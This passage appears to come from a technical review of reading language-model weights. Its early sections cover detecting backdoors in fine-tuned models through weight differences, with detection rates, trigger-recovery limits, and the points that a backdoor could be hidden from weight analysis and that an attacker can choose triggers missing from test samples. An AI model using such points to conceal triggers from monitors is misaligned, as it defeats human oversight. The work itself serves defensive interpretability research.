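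Filtering weights by ordinary text makes them easier to read, but it can also hide the connections that a safety researcher most wants to find. A connection used only by the backdoor has an effectiveness of zero on text without the trigger, just like a harmless interference weight, so TWERA would remove both.

Interference may itself be a risk. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that it is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. In the simple case of the French article about chess, an unfamiliar combination of familiar features switches both features off. The researchers think interference can probably be ignored when studying what a model has learned to do, but they aren't fully convinced.

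The best evidence for the argument comes from fine-tuned models whose original version is public. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the main directions of the difference, without using any of the fine-tuning data. Monitoring the model's activity along these directions caught a median of 100 percent of backdoor uses and 91 percent of questions about content that the model had been trained to forget, with few false alarms.

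However, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the range for backdoor prompts as 56 to 100 percent. It also quotes a limitation from the same work, that the method can detect only behaviours that occur in its calibration data. The weights supply the directions, but finding out what a direction does still requires text that activates it. A monitor of this kind can catch a trigger when it is used without revealing it beforehand.

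Recovering the trigger itself is harder. In a public competition, methods that searched for triggers using gradients recovered only about 16 percent of them on Pythia models, no better than guessing random sentences. An earlier method for BERT had more success with single-word triggers. It measured how far fine-tuning had moved each word's embedding, adjusted for the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 on this measure, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a newer method that needs clean fine-tuned versions of the same model for comparison, but no poisoned examples. The paper also cites a warning that a model with spare capacity might hide a backdoor well enough that weight analysis can't find it.

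These results show that weights can contain detectable traces of behaviour that ordinary text doesn't trigger. The methods compare two versions of a model and don't replace any component, so they don't show that a weight-derived replacement would preserve that behaviour in readable form. None of this work compares a weight-derived replacement with a transcoder on a model with a backdoor.

There are also reasons to doubt that most weight-derived replacements would do better. Calibrated sparse factors lose rare behaviours first, and a quadratic approximation that best fits typical inputs describes a rarely active neuron poorly. Only an exact rewriting of the weights is certain to keep the response to a trigger. It is also possible to look for a trigger outside the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also tests methods that compare two models' activations or output probabilities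 without knowing the trigger.

### How much data a reading requires

The data requirement depends on what a researcher wants to claim about a connection.

| Question | What it requires besides the weights | Amount used in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| How would one feature directly affect another if it were active? | Nothing | None |
| Are the two features active together in practice? | Activations on text like the text the model will receive | About 150 million tokens |
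| Does the connection change the model's predictions? | Output probabilities on such text | 537 million tokens |
| Does it improve the predictions? | Such text, including the correct next tokens | 1 billion tokens for 7,765 weights |
| Did fine-tuning add something unusual? | The original model's weights, and sometimes other fine-tuned versions | No fine-tuning data |

Raw virtual weights can need much less correction when the question is narrower. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition using only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. Most of the raw virtual weights between these features were understandable without further correction. They used the prompts only to select the features, but the resulting circuit applies only to addition.

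No amount of text can prove that a connection is unused. If two features are active together on a fraction $r$ of tokens, the chance of never seeing this in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-r)^N$, which is about 5 percent when $r$ is $3/N$. Finding no joint activity in 150 million tokens therefore only suggests a rate below about 1 in 50 million. A service that processes a billion tokens a day could still use the connection 20 times daily. This estimate is unreliable for a hidden trigger, because an attacker can choose a phrase that the sample doesn't contain.

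The amounts in the table also affect how the methods compare on data and computation. SWD needs only thousands of tokens to build its factors, but Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on over five times as much text as they had used to train their model. This measurement takes a single pass through the text, but it also relies on their transcoder, which they had already trained on about 1.6 billion activation vectors. A weight-derived replacement may therefore take less data to build but still require a lot of data to find out which connections matter in practice.

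## Can the parts be given meanings without running text through the model?

Knowing that a connection matters is of little use without knowing what it connects. Even a replacement that reproduces a component exactly can consist of thousands of unlabelled vectors. Researchers usually find out what a vector stands for by running text through the model and looking at when the vector is active. If they could work this out from the weights instead, a zero-data replacement would need no text at any stage.

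### Labels from examples

In the standard procedure, a language model labels a unit from passages that activate it. This dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2. If the passages all come from the unit's strongest activations, the label may miss what the unit does the rest of the time. Paulo and colleagues therefore drew four examples from each of ten activation levels. On weak activations, their labels for transcoder features remained more accurate than those for SAE features.

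Golimblevskaia and colleagues review four ways to score a label. A language model can use the label to predict how active the unit is on each token. It can sort passages into those that fit the label and those that don't, as in the detection test. It can write new sentences that fit the label, which researchers run through the model being studied to see whether they activate the unit. Finally, researchers can strengthen or remove the unit and check whether the concept in the label becomes more or less common in the studied model's output.

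A label can score well and still be imprecise, because tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive examples, while features are inactive on almost all tokens. Suppose a label correctly identifies 90 percent of the tokens where a feature is active and 80 percent of those where it is not. On a balanced test, its accuracy is 85 percent. But if the feature is active on one token in 1,000, then among 100,000 tokens the label picks out 90 correct ones and 19,980 wrong ones.

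### Running a model on its labels

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested feature labels by using them to run part of a model. They trained a skip transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. A language model labelled the features. Llama 3 8B then used each label to rate, from 0 to 9, how strongly the feature should activate on the last token of a passage. The transcoder's decoder turned these predictions into an MLP output, and the rest of Pythia ran on that output. Simulating every feature on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

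Llama predicted activity far too often, so Paulo and Belrose corrected its ratings with quantile normalisation. For each feature, this keeps the order of the ratings but changes their values to match the distribution of the feature's real activations. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, but Llama gives 200 of those 1,000 tokens a positive rating. The correction leaves only the highest-rated token active. If the right token had the fifth-highest rating, the simulated feature is active on the wrong token.

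Simulating every feature raised Pythia's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised it about as much. The transcoder with its real activations did much better, matching a checkpoint trained on 25 percent of the data. When Paulo and Belrose simulated a random subset of features instead of those with the best labels, the result was worse than setting the output to zero. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

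The main problem was false positives. On average, the simulator correctly predicted only about 80 percent of the cases where a feature was inactive. With 32,768 features, that leaves about 6,500 features wrongly predicted to be active per token, when only 32 should be. Even at 99 percent, there would be more than 300. Quantile normalisation removes most of these errors, but also many correct predictions.

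The simulated features did better than zeroing in one variant, where Paulo and Belrose matched the ratings to the real activations on the test passages themselves. This gives the simulator some information about those passages. They expect that correcting with a larger sample would also beat zeroing, but they did not have the resources to test this. The simulator, Llama 3 8B, is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of the same labels. The researchers who developed the newer labelling methods described below did not repeat this test.

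The experiment shows that a faithful replacement does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The transcoder works because its encoder calculates each activation from a vector of 768 numbers. A one-sentence label leaves out much of what those numbers determine, especially when the feature should be off. An exact replacement computed from the weights would have the same problem, because its accuracy would not make the labels of its parts more precise. The test was also lenient because it replaced only the encoder with words and kept the decoder vectors, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the labels explain what the features write.

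### Splitting neurons by vocabulary

Researchers can relate a weight vector $w$ to words by multiplying it by the output matrix $U$. The result, $z = Uw$, shows how much the vector raises or lowers the score of each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. For a polysemantic neuron, the tokens most affected are a mix of unrelated words. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which looks for nearby directions whose most affected tokens are more clearly related.

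ROTATE measures clarity by kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from all the others:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If a direction raises 10 of 1,000 tokens equally and leaves the rest unchanged, its kurtosis is 95. If it raises 500 of them, the kurtosis is −2. In two older models, the typical neuron that earlier work had linked to a single concept had a higher kurtosis than 90 to 95 percent of random neurons in the same layers.

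To find a direction $v$, ROTATE minimises

$$-\lambda\,\log\!\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\big) + 1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad v = \left(I - \frac{2hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right)w$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the remaining terms keep $v$ close to the neuron's own vector. Gradient descent adjusts $h$, which defines a reflection. A reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so the search can reach every direction. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stand out in $v$ and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. Finding them requires an iterative search but no text.

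One neuron in Gemma 2 2B activates positively on code and formulas that involve minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One channel of its gate vector relates to the word "negative" and another to "until", and its output vector also has channels for both subjects. A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", while a negative activation promotes "until" and "wait".

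Searches from different random starting points found nearly the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The channels also do more than reorder the neuron's own list of tokens. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the original vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what randomly chosen tokens would give, so showing that the channels describe the neuron requires other evidence.

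Avrahamy and colleagues did use text for this evidence. A language model labelled each channel from its 50 top tokens and up to five passages. In the first test, another language model wrote 40 sentences that fit the label and 40 that didn't, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In the second test, a judge saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had to choose the right channel's label from five. The table gives the percentage of successes for ROTATE, for the better of two SAE baselines, and for a random baseline, in that order.

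| Model and layer | Labels that passed the sentence test | Passages matched to the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71 / 49 / 25 | 55 / 44 / 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58 / 46 / 20 | 49 / 41 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46 / 34 / 17 | 55 / 42 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47 / 37 / 24 | 60 / 49 / 20 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, but more than half of its labels for Gemma failed the sentence test. The SAE baselines are also fairly weak, because they use the 15 SAE features closest in direction to the neuron's vector, and those SAEs weren't trained to split neurons. The rotation itself does seem to matter, since only 10 percent of the labels passed the sentence test when Avrahamy and colleagues read off the original vector's top tokens in batches of 50.

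They also removed single channels from a neuron's gate vector. This brought activation close to zero on passages assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. Part of this result follows from the setup, because they assigned each passage to the channel with the largest dot product with the passage's residual-stream vector, and removing a channel subtracts a multiple of that same dot product.

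Combining the channel labels gives a description of the whole neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, a judge preferred these descriptions to labels from an optimised activation-based method on 63 to 69 percent of moderately strong activations. But the judge saw only passages that activate the neuron, so a description could win by listing many topics. One description that mentions sleep, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays, among other things, won on a passage of C++ code. Such a description would probably produce many false positives in Paulo and Belrose's test.

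### Reading transcoder features from weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens labels the features of an already trained transcoder. It needs neither a text dataset nor a language model to write the labels. It compares a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens with exceptionally high scores. It then adds tokens from the labels of the earlier features most strongly connected to this one. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps those that activate the feature.

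The tokens from earlier features can be essential for interpreting a feature. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "all", but the tokens closest to its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose closest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with two sets of activation-based labels on four measures. Clarity is high if sentences written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on ordinary passages that fit the label than on others. Purity is high if the feature is active only on passages that fit the label. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the concept appears in the model's output. The table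 shows average scores over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B; the best possible score is 1.

| Measure | WeightLens | Public labels on Neuronpedia | Labels from the strongest activations in 2.3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens gives clear labels, but the features it labels are often also active on text the labels don't cover, which explains the lower purity. For example, one feature responds to Python code that draws plots. WeightLens finds a connection to it from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discards these words because they don't activate the later feature on their own. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but misrepresents its main use. Faithfulness scores are similarly low for all the labels. Golimblevskaia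 and colleagues suggest that changing a single transcoder feature has little effect because other parts of the model do similar work.

WeightLens found confirmed tokens for 59 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 33 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, it did worst in the middle layers, where many features respond only in particular contexts. Activation-based labels were also poor for features without confirmed tokens, so these features are harder to describe by either method.

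### Adding context

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens, which uses text to interpret features that depend on context. It samples 100 passages from across the range of a feature's activations and identifies the earlier tokens that contributed through attention. It then hides the other tokens, groups passages that activate the feature through similar circuits, and has a language model describe each group.

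Hiding irrelevant context can reveal a pattern that the active tokens don't show. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma responds to many unrelated words, but the text left visible contains words such as "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds to things already mentioned. Another feature, in layer 21, responds to "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of".

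The extra information takes more computation. Analysing 1,000 features took about 8 hours on one A100 GPU, after 5 hours of recording activations. At that rate, labelling all the features in Gemma's transcoders, which have 16,384 in each of 26 layers, would take about 3,400 hours.

### Programs for single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of single weights. They mainly studied two small transformers that other researchers had trained with 98 to 99 percent of the weights at zero. To describe a nonzero weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in a sample of text the model's predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to pick out those places. One function, for example, returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

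To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function is true. Recovery is the share of the rise in loss that this avoids. They also kept the weight only where the function is false, which should avoid little of the rise. If this share is called the inverse,

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only where the function is true reduces the rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the function is false reduces the rise to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function must also be true on no more than half of all tokens, since one that is always true would get a perfect score.

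The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that have a passing function. The last column includes only weights whose functions passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model of children's stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
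| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives a success rate of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, but the results don't contain those figures. By the strictest measure, the rates are 15.0 and 9.6 percent. Using a different language model to write the functions also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better than the dense ones.

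Most of the functions check only one token, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. This is enough for some weights, such as the input weights of a neuron that responds to numbers in the model of Python code, which have separate functions for numbers of one, two and three digits. Other weights need more context. For a weight that helps the model close quotation marks, the best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and the score rose to 0.83 when functions could use the previous eight tokens.

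These weights are real parts of the model, so the method describes them directly, without a replacement. But it uses text at every stage, like the programs that Hayes and colleagues fitted to attention heads. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a function describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. For ordinary dense models, the method explains almost none of the weights.

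### Where weights connect to words

A language model's weights connect to things people can name in only a few places, mainly the token embeddings and the output scores. The other weights relate internal directions that have no labels. Researchers can therefore read meaning from weights most easily when a short, strong chain of connections leads to particular tokens. This works for features that respond to a word in any context or make certain words more likely.

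A feature that responds to something the text has already mentioned is harder to interpret without running text, because the attention patterns that bring in this information change with the text. Examples are also needed to find where a feature stays off, which was the main weakness of the labels in Paulo and Belrose's test. ROTATE also can't find functions that don't align with the vocabulary, such as adjusting the model's confidence or tracking position.

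Weights can still reduce the number of examples needed. CircuitLens labels made from 24 million tokens of text had an average clarity of 0.43, the same as labels made from the strongest activations in 2.3 billion tokens. Adding the words that WeightLens found raised this to 0.51. Using CircuitLens on the 2.3 billion tokens instead raised it to 0.62, so the weights made up for only some of the missing text.
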